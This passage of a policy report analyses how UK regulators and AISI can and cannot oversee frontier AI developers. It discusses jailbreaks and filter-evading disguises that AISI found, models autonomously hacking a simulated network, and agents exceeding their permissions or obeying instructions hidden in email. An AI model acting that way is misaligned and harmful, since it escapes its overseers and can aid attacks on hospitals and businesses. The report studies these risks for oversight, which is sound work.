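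Both investigations began only after users had shared the images and the harm was public. Neither regulator had a right to insist on testing Grok's image generator before people could use it.

### What Parliament did about chatbots

On 16 February 2026 the UK government announced that it would close a "legal loophole" and make every chatbot provider comply with the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. On 18 March the House of Lords voted for a tougher measure, which would make it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain kinds of content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the existing regime, and the act that received royal assent at the end of April gave ministers the power to do so.

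Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These are the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most important for online services to prevent. An AI service is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if little of its content is made that way. Ministers can extend the existing duties on social networks and search engines to AI services, and can give Ofcom the same powers to demand information and impose fines.

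The regulations could reach the Californian company, because they may cover services provided from abroad that have the same kinds of link with Britain that the act requires of social networks and search engines. The definition of an AI service is wide enough to cover the public chatbot and probably the paid interface. It would probably not cover a copy of an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer, because that is not an internet service. It would probably also exclude a model that the developer uses only on its private network.

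Ministers could also regulate a service's design, as far as it relates to illegal AI-generated content. Social networks must already reassess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to their service. If ministers applied this duty to AI services, the company might have to assess a new model's risks before adding it to the chatbot. That would be closer to a test before release than anything Ofcom can require of the company now. But the company would do the assessment itself, and the regulations would not necessarily give Ofcom or AISI access to the unreleased model.

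It is less clear that the regulations would help the hospital. The list of priority offences that Parliament approved in 2023 includes terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not the main hacking offences in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The new power is therefore much better suited to a criminal who uses the model to defraud people than to one who uses it to break into a server. Ministers can add offences to the list.

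The new power is also limited to harm to individuals in Britain. The Online Safety Act defines harm as physical or psychological harm, and section 248 forbids ministers from using the new power to change that definition. An attack on a hospital that delayed patients' operations might qualify, but the theft of a company's designs probably would not. Parliament wrote the power to deal with abusive images, fraud and similar crimes, so ministers would have to stretch it to cover frontier risks in general.

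So far the power has not given chatbot providers any new duties. It has been in force since royal assent, but both Houses must approve the regulations before they take effect. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations before then. The law firm Winston Taylor thought the change unlikely before 2027 (*Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act*, 2026). In June Narayan told Parliament that the government was using the power to bring unregulated chatbots under the illegal content duties (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). The gap that Ofcom described in February remains until the regulations take effect.

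Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, another law firm's summary, points out that section 248 covers only illegal conduct, although chatbots can also produce dangerous material that is legal. A separate Act, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, may help with some of that legal material, because ministers can use it to restrict children's access to particular services or features.

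The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), published in July, sets out how ministers plan to use that power. Companies will have to keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and prevent other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play. The first regulations, on social media, are due before Parliament by the end of 2026, and ministers promised more within a year of the document's publication. These are useful protections for children, but they would not affect the adult who attacks the hospital.

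The *Crime and Policing Act* also created offences for people who make certain AI tools. According to Winston Taylor, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with limited exceptions, and to make or supply a "nudification" tool, which produces fake intimate images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes the first offence as covering models "optimised" to create abuse material. This wording covers a model adapted for that purpose more clearly than a general-purpose model that can produce such material when its safeguards fail.

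A similar offence has covered hacking tools for years. Under the Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used to break into computers. A seller of ready-made hacking software is an obvious target for prosecution. The Californian company would reply that most of its customers use the model for ordinary work and that defenders need the same skills as attackers. Prosecutors would have to prove what the company believed, and might also have to persuade a court that access to a remote model counts as supplying a program. Even a successful prosecution would come after the release and would not give a regulator power to demand a test.

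### What customers and competitors can expect

Consumer law applies when a business deals with people who are buying mainly for private use. It covers the Californian company's chatbot subscriptions but generally not its sales to the bank or to software firms. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has let the CMA decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. The CMA can demand information, order the company to stop an unfair practice, require it to compensate customers, and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. It can act against foreign companies that direct their business at British consumers.

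If the company falsely advertised that the chatbot could not be used for hacking, the CMA could act, but the company might comply by correcting the advertisement without changing the model. Consumer law protects buyers from unfair treatment. The hospital bought nothing from the developer, and the criminal, who did buy a subscription, has no complaint because the model worked well.

Competition law has an equally indirect connection with safety. The CMA can investigate companies, including those abroad, for agreements that restrict competition in Britain or for abuse of a dominant position, and can again fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. It might order a dominant developer to stop favouring its own products or to deal fairly with a rival, but it could not order one to make its model worse at hacking, because a dangerous product is not in itself anti-competitive. Competition law may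 even discourage some kinds of caution, since rival developers that agreed to delay their most dangerous models would need legal advice on whether they were unlawfully restricting supply.

The CMA's digital markets powers apply to companies that it designates as having strategic market status. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in general search, including the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The CMA can set rules for a designated company's future conduct, but Parliament limited the purposes of those rules to fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency. The CMA might require a company to explain a product clearly to its users, but it would find it hard to justify requiring a test before release of whether a model could help someone attack a hospital.

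The CMA can also review mergers, and has used this power to examine partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for investigation under the merger rules, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. A merger review can delay or block a deal, but it leaves each company free to release its models.

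### A model with no declared purpose

Medical device law requires evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, which makes it the closest of these regimes to what critics want for frontier models. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software can be a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and performs as intended, and an independent body must assess the evidence for riskier devices. A foreign manufacturer must register its devices with the MHRA through a representative in Britain. The MHRA can demand information and have unsafe devices withdrawn from the market. Breaking the rules can be a criminal offence, with an unlimited fine in England and Wales and a possible prison sentence.

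All of this depends on the intended purpose, which the MHRA judges from the manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising. The Californian company sells its model as an assistant for writing, programming and answering questions. A doctor might paste a patient's test results into the chatbot, ask what is wrong and get a very good answer, but this use does not by itself make the model a medical device, because the company has not offered it for diagnosis. In 2023 the MHRA said that general-purpose language models were unlikely to qualify if their developers made no medical claims for them, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably would.

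If one of the software firms uses the paid interface to build and sell a diagnostic tool, it becomes the manufacturer of a medical device. It must produce evidence about the product, even though it did not train the most important component and can't fully inspect it. The Californian company may help by sharing its test results, but it does not take on duties to the MHRA just because a customer has found a medical use for the model. Those duties could begin if the company advertised the model to hospitals as a way to diagnose patients.

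The MHRA needs to know a product's purpose to judge its safety, as it does with drugs. But this means a developer can avoid medical regulation by making fewer claims for a model without changing what the model can do. Even if the developer declared a medical purpose, medical device law would do little to prevent hacking, because the MHRA would assess whether the device was secure against attack, not whether someone could use it to attack a hospital.

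### What each regulator could do about the hacking model

The table shows what each regulator could require of the Californian company. The Financial Conduct Authority's row omits its separate powers over critical suppliers to financial firms.

| Regulator | Require a test before release? | Demand information? | Order a fix? | Stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | No, but the company must assess high-risk uses of personal data | Yes, about personal data | Yes, for a breach of data protection law | Only by stopping the use of personal data |
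| Ofcom, under present law | No | Yes, for its online safety work | Only where the Online Safety Act covers the chatbot | No, but a court could block a regulated service after serious breaches |
| Ofcom, if ministers use the new power | Possibly a risk assessment by the company | Yes, if the regulations provide for it | Yes, for breaches of the new duties | Possibly a court-ordered block after serious breaches |
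| CMA | No | Yes, in a consumer or competition case | Yes, for unfair or anti-competitive conduct | Not because the model can hack |
| MHRA | No, because the model has no medical purpose | Mainly to check whether it is a medical device | No | No |
| FCA | No | From the bank | It can make the bank change how it uses the model | No, but it can restrict the bank's use |

A regulator might try to use one of these powers for a broader purpose. For example, if the ICO found a serious breach in how the company had collected its training data, it could order changes that also delayed the model. But the ICO would need to justify the order on data protection grounds. If the company could show that the real aim was to keep a hacking tool off the market, it would have a good chance of overturning the order on appeal, since a regulator must use its powers for the purposes for which Parliament granted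 them. Ministers should not rely on data protection law to stop a dangerous model, because the model may not involve a data protection breach.

Larger fines would not help much, because the company can release the hacking model without doing anything the regulators could fine it for. The possible fines are already serious even for a frontier developer. With a turnover of £20 billion, the company could face a penalty of up to £2 billion from the CMA, and an Ofcom fine could be nearly as large if most of that revenue counted.

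The ICO's investigation of xAI shows that regulators have some power over frontier developers, so the claim that these developers are outside every regulator's remit is not literally true. But they owe no general safety duty, because even the new chatbot power is limited to certain crimes and certain kinds of harm. No regulator in Britain can require an independent test of a frontier model's dangerous abilities before release, and Reynolds rejected compulsory testing in December, Business Quarter reported.

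## Reaching developers through the sectors that depend on them

Regulators that can't give orders to a model developer may still be able to influence it through its customers. The FCA can give a UK bank good reason to question its Californian supplier before using its chatbot to deal with borrowers in arrears. If enough banks depend on the same supplier, the Treasury can put it under the financial regulators' oversight. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create a similar power for sectors such as energy, water, transport and health. If these arrangements worked well enough, the UK might not need a separate duty on developers.

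### What a bank knows about the model it buys

A bank that buys in a service stays responsible for managing the risks, so it has a reason to ask the developer for protections in the contract, such as test results, warning before the model changes and help when something goes wrong. The bank's duty can then become a contractual obligation on the developer, though only the bank can enforce that obligation.

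The arrangement depends on the bank being able to judge what it is buying. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Across all AI systems the share was 39%, up from 33%.

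Only 24% of respondents said they relied on deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. For bought systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances, a figure also reported in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The 24% and 81% total more than 100%, so some firms evidently rely on both.

These figures were self-reported by 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full survey. The respondents also differed from those in 2024, which may explain part of the increase. A bought-in system need not contain a frontier model, since a fraud detection tool from a small specialist would count too. The survey is good evidence that financial firms depend on suppliers they don't fully understand, but it doesn't measure how much they depend on the few companies that build the most capable models.

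A company can reasonably rely on a vendor's assurance when a regulator has examined the evidence behind it, as airlines do when they buy engines. No British regulator has done this for a general-purpose model, so a bank that accepts the developer's assurance is usually relying on the developer's account of its own tests. About a third of firms named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI systems.

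Firms could also do more with the access they already have. DIGIT reported that 94% of those completing the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Even without the developer's help, the FCA can press a bank to monitor how its chatbot treats borrowers. Better supervision of banks might do more to reduce harms to their own customers, and do it sooner, than a new law on developers.

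Bargaining power is a harder problem. In the 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). A large international bank may be able to negotiate with one of these suppliers, but a building society will probably get the standard contract. If the FCA tells the building society to demand more, it may have to stop using the model.

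Even a powerful customer will mostly ask for what it needs. The bank in Leeds cares whether the model gives borrowers correct answers and keeps their details private. It has much less reason to ask whether the model would help a stranger break into a hospital. It might worry about being attacked itself, since 57% of respondents rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe. But if the bank insisted on tougher contract terms, it would bear the whole cost, and the developer could still sell the same abilities to somebody else.

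### How the Treasury puts a supplier under oversight

In 2017 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, began monitoring the risk created when many financial firms rely on the same outside company. In 2021 it concluded that the growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight of them. Parliament responded with the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party.

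HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the usual steps:

1. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury must also consult the regulators.
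3. The Treasury decides, generally within another three months, whether the company meets the legal test.
4. If it does, the Treasury designates the company by regulations, which Parliament neither debates nor approves, and tells the company which of its services are material.
5. The three regulators jointly oversee those services from the date the regulations take effect.

The test is whether a failure or disruption of the company's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential activities, how many firms use them, and what kinds of firms those are. A supplier that matters a great deal to one bank would therefore be unlikely to qualify, but one that is moderately important to most banks might.

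Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* says a designated company must follow six fundamental rules, much like the high-level principles that apply to financial firms. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists more specific requirements: the company must test how its service would cope with severe scenarios, report incidents in stages to the regulators and affected firms, assess its own compliance, and submit to reviews by outside experts.

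If the Californian company had these duties, an outside expert could examine part of its operation, and the company could no longer decide alone whether to tell anyone about a serious failure in its service to banks. Some of this looks like the verification and incident reporting that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found missing.

But the regulators would be examining how resilient a service is. They might ask what happens to borrowers if the model is unavailable for two days, or if a faulty update makes it misstate repayment terms at 40 banks at once. They would have no obvious reason to ask how well the model writes hacking tools, because a model that helps criminals can still work reliably for banks.

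Designation also differs from authorisation, the permission a bank needs before it can open. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* makes this distinction and describes the oversight as limited to the resilience of services to financial firms. The developer would not need the regulators' approval to start operating or release its next model to the public.

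### Nine suppliers, none of them a stand-alone model developer

The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, a year and a half after the regime began. They covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, all for cloud services. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four providers.

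The Treasury designated five more critical third parties in November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). They supply products such as market data, investment software and payment systems. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is building models.

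Some of the nine belong to groups that build frontier models. Google's cloud company, for example, has the same parent as Google DeepMind. The regulators can reach these groups, but only through the services that the Treasury considers material. The public list names the companies but doesn't show whether those services include any hosted AI model. If a bank runs another developer's model on Amazon's cloud, the regulators can ask Amazon how it keeps the service running, but Amazon may know little more than the bank about how the developer trained the model.

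The law does not exclude model developers. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* says that critical third parties may include providers of technology, data and operational services. The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. By November, the government had designated cloud providers but no specialist AI company.

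One possible explanation is that no developer yet meets the test. The Bank of England and FCA survey found that 80% of firms completing the full version had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Only 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, and no more than 9% expected to use them within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. If one developer's models stopped working now, many programmers' and analysts' work would be disrupted, but most payments would probably still go through. The same failure could be much more serious in a few years.

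EU officials indicated at a discussion in Paris in early December that dedicated AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight through the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Britain could do the same without a new act, which would be a sensible precaution against an outage or a bad update. The process usually takes six months, so the government should start it before the first serious failure.

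The Treasury can designate a company only once the financial system depends on it, so designation does not work as a licence for frontier models. A new developer with an exceptionally dangerous model but no customers in the City of London would not qualify, nor would one that had built such a model but used it only internally.

### Critical suppliers to essential services

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 apply a similar idea outside finance. They require providers of essential services, including drinking water, energy, transport and health, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. They also cover some digital services, including cloud computing. Twelve regulators run the regime, according to ADS's *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*. The hospital that the criminal attacked may well be a "regulated person", meaning an organisation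 with duties under these rules.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend the regime to data centres and larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the new categories apply to organisations that provide the relevant services in Britain, even if they are established elsewhere.

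As introduced, the bill set four main conditions for designating a critical supplier:

- it supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulator oversees under the NIS regime;
- it relies on network and information systems to make that supply;
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service that its customer provides;
- the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society.

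None of these conditions requires the supplier to be British. Suppose an electricity network pays the Californian company for a model that helps its engineers decide how to route power. The company supplies the network directly and runs the model on its own servers. If an attack on those servers could cause blackouts across the north of England, the energy regulator would have a strong case for designating the company. Smith is therefore right that a foreign developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier.

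The argument gets weaker as the developer gets further from the essential service. If the electricity network operator buys the model through a cloud provider, the cloud provider is the direct supplier and the developer only supplies the cloud provider. A regulator might find in the contracts that the developer also has a direct relationship with the operator, perhaps because it provides technical support, but the regulator could not assume this.

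Smith also suggests that a developer could come into scope if the electricity network builds on the developer's open-weight model. This looks harder to fit with the conditions. If the network downloads the model for free from a public website, the developer is not obviously supplying it directly. The third condition would also be difficult to meet, because an attack on the developer's systems would not interrupt a copy running on the network's own computers. The network would remain responsible for its own use of the copy.

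So the bill would not reach a developer simply because someone in an essential service uses its model. If a staff member used a chatbot to tidy up a report, that would not make the chatbot's developer critical, because losing the chatbot would not interrupt anything important.

The 2018 regulations could also apply to a developer without any designation. They already cover many cloud computing services, and a developer that rents out a model on its own servers could arguably be providing one. It would then be responsible for the security of that service. Whether or not the Californian company is designated, though, the rules would mainly concern attacks on it and failures of its systems, so it could protect its servers and still rent the model to a criminal.

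### What the clause on AI agents would add

The government's amendment of 19 October went beyond ordinary cyber-attacks by adding a clause on the loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The House of Lords agreed to it on 26 October. The clause lets ministers make regulations but does not itself impose detailed duties.

A week before tabling it, Narayan had told Parliament that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI systems "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". For example, a water company might give an agent permission to find faults in its pumps, and the agent might then change the pumps' settings. An ordinary cyber security rule could easily fail to cover this, because no outsider would have attacked the company and the agent might be working exactly as its developer built it.

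Smith reads the clause as a broad power over AI companies, whereas the government says in its factsheet that the clause is not a general framework for regulating AI. The factsheet is good evidence of what ministers plan to do, but it does not limit what the clause's wording allows, so a later government could read it more broadly.

The rest of the bill limits the clause more effectively than the factsheet does. The bill places duties on organisations in the NIS regime, and its purpose is to protect the computer systems on which essential services depend. A developer that is neither a regulated service provider nor a designated critical supplier would have no duties under the clause, however dangerous its model. Smith's argument for reaching developers also depends on this structure, since it brings them under the bill as critical suppliers.

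The most plausible reading therefore falls between Smith's and the factsheet's. If the electricity network's supplier were designated as critical, ministers might be able to require it to test whether its agents stay within their instructions, at least when they work for the network. This would be the closest British law has come to compulsory safety testing of a frontier model. But the test would be tied to an essential service, so ministers would struggle to justify using it to examine every dangerous ability of every model the company builds.

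The clause also has little to do with misuse. When the criminal uses a model to break into the hospital, the model does what the criminal asks, so there is no loss of control. The hospital would have to report the attack and might receive useful help, but regulations about losing control of an agent would not naturally require the developer to make the model refuse such requests.

Much depends on how the regulations define the problem. An agent that works faster than anyone can read its logs may have no oversight, even if it behaves perfectly. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an email is under the wrong person's control. Another agent might start to exceed its permissions and stop when a member of staff notices. If the regulations covered only cases that had already disrupted a service, regulators would miss many of the warnings that Narayan said he wanted to capture.

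The amendment could be most useful in helping regulators learn from incidents. Written evidence on the bill, published by UK Parliament, had identified a weakness in the existing reports. Regulators consider how much disruption an incident causes, how many users it affects, how long it lasts and how far it spreads, but not whether AI was involved. A new kind of failure can therefore look like an ordinary one and happen again elsewhere.

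The evidence proposed adding a marker for machine learning to incident reports. The national team that handles cyber incidents would pass marked reports to AISI, whose staff would look for patterns and help warn other essential services. If agents built on the same model exceeded their permissions at a water company in March and a rail operator in April, AISI could notice a connection that the two sectors' regulators might miss.

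This would be a real improvement, partly because AISI would not depend on the developer's goodwill to get the information. But AISI would still learn only about incidents at organisations with a duty to report. A British reporting duty would not have covered the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face unless one of those companies was a regulated person and the incident affected systems the British rules protect.

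Telecompaper reports that the government also proposed restricting information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. British authorities could therefore warn their American counterparts about an American model, but they could not use this route to tell China about a fault in a Chinese model, even if Chinese essential services relied on it.

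### Orders in an emergency

The bill would also let a secretary of state issue directions to regulated persons. The UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, last updated in March 2026, before the Lords amended the bill, describes two conditions for doing so. A compromise of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, must create a risk to national security, and the direction must be necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security.

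A direction can require an organisation to do or refrain from doing something within a set time. In the government's example, a hostile state is hiding in the network of an essential service, and the minister might order the operator to look for the intruder and remove it. The same wording would seem to let a minister order the operator of the electricity network to disconnect an AI agent that a hostile state had taken control of.

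Ministers can also give directions to designated critical suppliers. If the Californian company were one, a minister could perhaps order it to investigate whether somebody had tampered with the model it was supplying to the network. This would be a strong power over a developer, and more immediate than any the financial regulators appear to have over critical third parties. But the first condition for using it is a threat to particular systems, which a minister would have trouble showing if they merely believed that the company's next model was too capable to release.

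The minister must normally consult the organisation before giving a direction and put a copy of the direction before Parliament. Both duties have exceptions for national security, and the duty to publish also has one for serious harm to somebody's commercial interests. The organisation can ask a court to review the decision. These are reasonable protections for an emergency power, but the exceptions mean the public might never learn that a minister had given a direction about an AI system.

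An organisation that disobeys a direction could face a penalty of up to 10% of its turnover or £17 million, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 a day if the breach continues. For the Californian company that could again mean £2 billion, but the government intends to presume that only the turnover of the organisation that received the direction counts. If that was a British subsidiary with a turnover of £200 million, the maximum would normally fall to £20 million. The regulations would set out when to include the rest of the group's turnover, which could matter more to a frontier developer than the percentage.

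### Keeping a risky supplier out

In August 2026 the government considered going further by banning essential services from buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*).

Britain already has a power of this kind in telecommunications. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, ministers can name a supplier as a risk to national security and restrict how telecoms companies use its equipment. In 2022 they ordered operators to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The orders bound the operators, so ministers did not need Huawei to obey them. This is the main advantage of the approach when the supplier is abroad.

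A similar power over AI could work even against a developer that refuses to deal with British officials. A minister who thought a Chinese open-weight model might contain a hidden weakness could issue an order keeping it out of power stations and hospitals. A developer might also agree to answer questions about security if it would otherwise lose every customer in the British energy sector.

However, software can be harder to identify than a 5G mast. A developer can build a new product on an open-weight model, change its name and sell it to a British supplier, and the electricity network's operator may not know where the model came from. A ban would need to come with a duty on suppliers to say which models their products contain, or operators could break it without realising.

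A ban is also poorly suited to the companies on which Britain depends most. Ministers might readily exclude a model that few essential services use, but if hospitals and the government's own cyber defenders already relied on a leading American model, removing it might be more dangerous than keeping it. The order would bind only buyers in essential services, so criminals could keep using the banned model.

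### When the powers could take effect

The Lords agreed the AI agent clause at the last stage at which they could make substantial changes to the bill. Smith fairly complained that this left almost no time for scrutiny, as the government had tabled the clause only a week before the vote. The bill had begun in the Commons, so MPs still had to approve the Lords' changes before it could receive royal assent.

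Parliament will be able to examine the details again when ministers bring forward the regulations, but probably less effectively. MPs and peers can usually accept or reject regulations but not amend them, so they could not easily keep a useful reporting duty while removing an inspection power they thought too broad.

ADS expected the bill to take effect in phases after royal assent, and the power to issue directions needs secondary legislation first. To designate the Californian company as a critical supplier and put duties on it, a regulator would then have to show that an essential service depended on the company and give the company a chance to respond. Designation would apply to the company, not to a particular model, so the regulator would not have to start again each time the company supplied the electricity network with a new model.

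## How well voluntary access has worked

Until ministers make regulations under the cyber bill, British testers can examine a frontier model before release only if the developer consents. AISI has worked on that basis since 2023. It has found serious weaknesses in leading models, and companies have fixed some of them. But in September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model without giving it to AISI first, and the White House reportedly asked two companies to keep other new models from British testers.

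### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, where a wider group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, backed a statement on testing new models before and after release.

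Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, later described the result as an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute", in comments reproduced by wired-gov. The statement was looser than that. It referred to governments and companies working together on testing, but did not specify which models the companies had to hand over, in what form, or how long before launch. A company that gave AISI the finished product for a few days could plausibly claim to have met its commitment.

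Sixteen companies made more detailed commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later, but these commitments had less to do with AISI. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below it. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. On outside testing, companies mainly had to explain how, if at all, governments and others were involved, so a developer could honour the commitments without giving AISI access to a model.

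The government later signed separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind that December. They cover joint research and sharing technical information as well as testing, so they give AISI a closer relationship with the companies than Bletchley did. But OpenAI's memorandum is, by its own terms, voluntary and not legally binding, so the government could not sue if OpenAI stopped cooperating.

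### What AISI sees and what it can publish

A cooperative developer can show AISI far more than it shows a customer. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given AISI and its American counterpart early prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with the safeguards removed, and the scores its filters gave to suspicious messages. OpenAI said the same month that AISI had seen the reasoning of a system that monitored its ChatGPT agent for misuse. This information lets testers see why an attack failed and adjust the next one, whereas an ordinary criminal has to guess. Safeguards that withstand AISI's attacks therefore deserve more confidence than those tested only by attackers without such access.

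Evaluators often have little time for testing. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published their first joint tests of named models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and warned that they had worked for a limited period with limited resources. They tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards.

AISI sends its findings to the developer and publishes only some of them. It has good reason to withhold a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, but secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. When AISI first published results, in May 2024, it identified the models only by colour, so a business choosing between them could not tell which company's model had the weakest safeguards. AISI now often names the models. Developers also summarise its work in the safety reports they publish at launch, but they choose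 what to include.

AISI cannot make a developer provide a model, fix a weakness or delay a release. It said in 2024 that it did not declare models safe and was not responsible for companies' decisions to release them. So when a company says that AISI tested its model, this does not mean that AISI approved it, and AISI may have found many problems.

AISI is limited less by money than by its need for developers' consent. The taskforce that became AISI started with £100 million in 2023, and AISI's budget is now £80 million. A larger budget would let it test models more thoroughly, but would not give it access to a model that a developer had decided to withhold.

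### Weaknesses found and fixed

Ministers say AISI has tested more than 30 models, a figure Narayan repeated in April 2026. The total shows that cooperation has been routine, but it includes only the models AISI saw and counts a quick look at a finished product the same as a month of close study. Westminster Brief reported that a government speaker went further in May, claiming that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. That engagement could have been a full test or a few meetings.

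AISI's findings on safeguards are more informative than the number of models. In May 2024 it reported that all the models whose safeguards it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts worded to make a model answer a request it should refuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But they had become harder to find. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one in an earlier model and more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

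This was real progress, and AISI probably contributed to it. OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses while testing the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said that one method found by AISI and its US counterpart had led it to restructure part of its safeguards rather than just patch the weakness. The method disguised harmful requests in ways the filters failed to recognise, and a patch for one disguise would have left others available.

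In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. They also point out that safety nonprofits around the world use AISI's testing tools and that ten other countries have set up similar organisations. If the government had waited for a statute in 2023, it might have spent the following years drafting powers without building the expertise to use them.

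Most of these repairs suited the companies too. A developer that builds a filter to block questions about pathogens wants it to work, and AISI was offering expert help for free. OpenAI describes a similar process for GPT-6 Astra. Internal and external testers tried to get round the safeguards, and the company fixed what they found, then reran old attacks to check that the fixes still worked. Companies need the least persuasion to do this kind of safety work, because they can usually still sell the product.

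### GPT-6 Astra and the simulated network

AISI's most striking recent result came from testing models' capabilities rather than their safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

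The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

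The test conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might detect and stop the intrusion, and a customer using the public version would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. Even so, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that ability increased a lot in a short time. The cost is also worrying, because an attacker who can try again for $50 does not need a high success rate.

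A government could not have learned this result from the public product, so it is a good example of what voluntary cooperation can provide. It was also useful to people who do not regulate AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

But AISI published the result about three months after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI already classed that model's cyber abilities as "critical", so AISI was largely confirming a danger the company had acknowledged. AISI could warn hospitals and banks, but it had no power to restrict who used the model. It said only that it expected to test other companies' frontier models in future. Until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to judge whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or simply the first to be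 tested this way.

### The models AISI did not get

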